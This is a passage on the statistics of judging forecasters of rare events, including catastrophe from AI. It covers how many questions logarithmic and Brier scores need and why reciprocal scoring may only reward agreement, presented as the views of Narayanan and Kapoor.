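The result depends heavily on the assumption that F and G forecast different events. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give identical forecasts for 99% of the events. About 100,000 questions would then be enough with either score, which is still far more than any person could answer. If every event also had a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 questions would be enough with the logarithmic score. About five of those events would happen, and the comparison would depend mostly on them.

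Ordinary track records are nearly useless for identifying forecasters who overestimate rare events, but a tournament of only unlikely events could identify them. To test whether someone who gives a probability of one in a thousand should have said one in a million, the tournament would have to include events far less likely than 1%, which would require many more questions.

Underestimates are easier to catch than overestimates. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range. Under either the logarithmic or the Brier score, someone who thinks 10% and 0.01% are equally likely to be the true chance does best, on average, by reporting the arithmetic mean, about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most people would take "what the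 forecaster believes" to mean something closer to the median, which can be far lower when the range is this wide.

Reciprocal scoring doesn't remove the difficulty, because it rewards agreement with other forecasters, who may share the same mistake. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower chances of catastrophe from every source. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published medians to become a natural point for later forecasters to agree on. If that happens, estimates in future tournaments could converge without any new evidence about AI.
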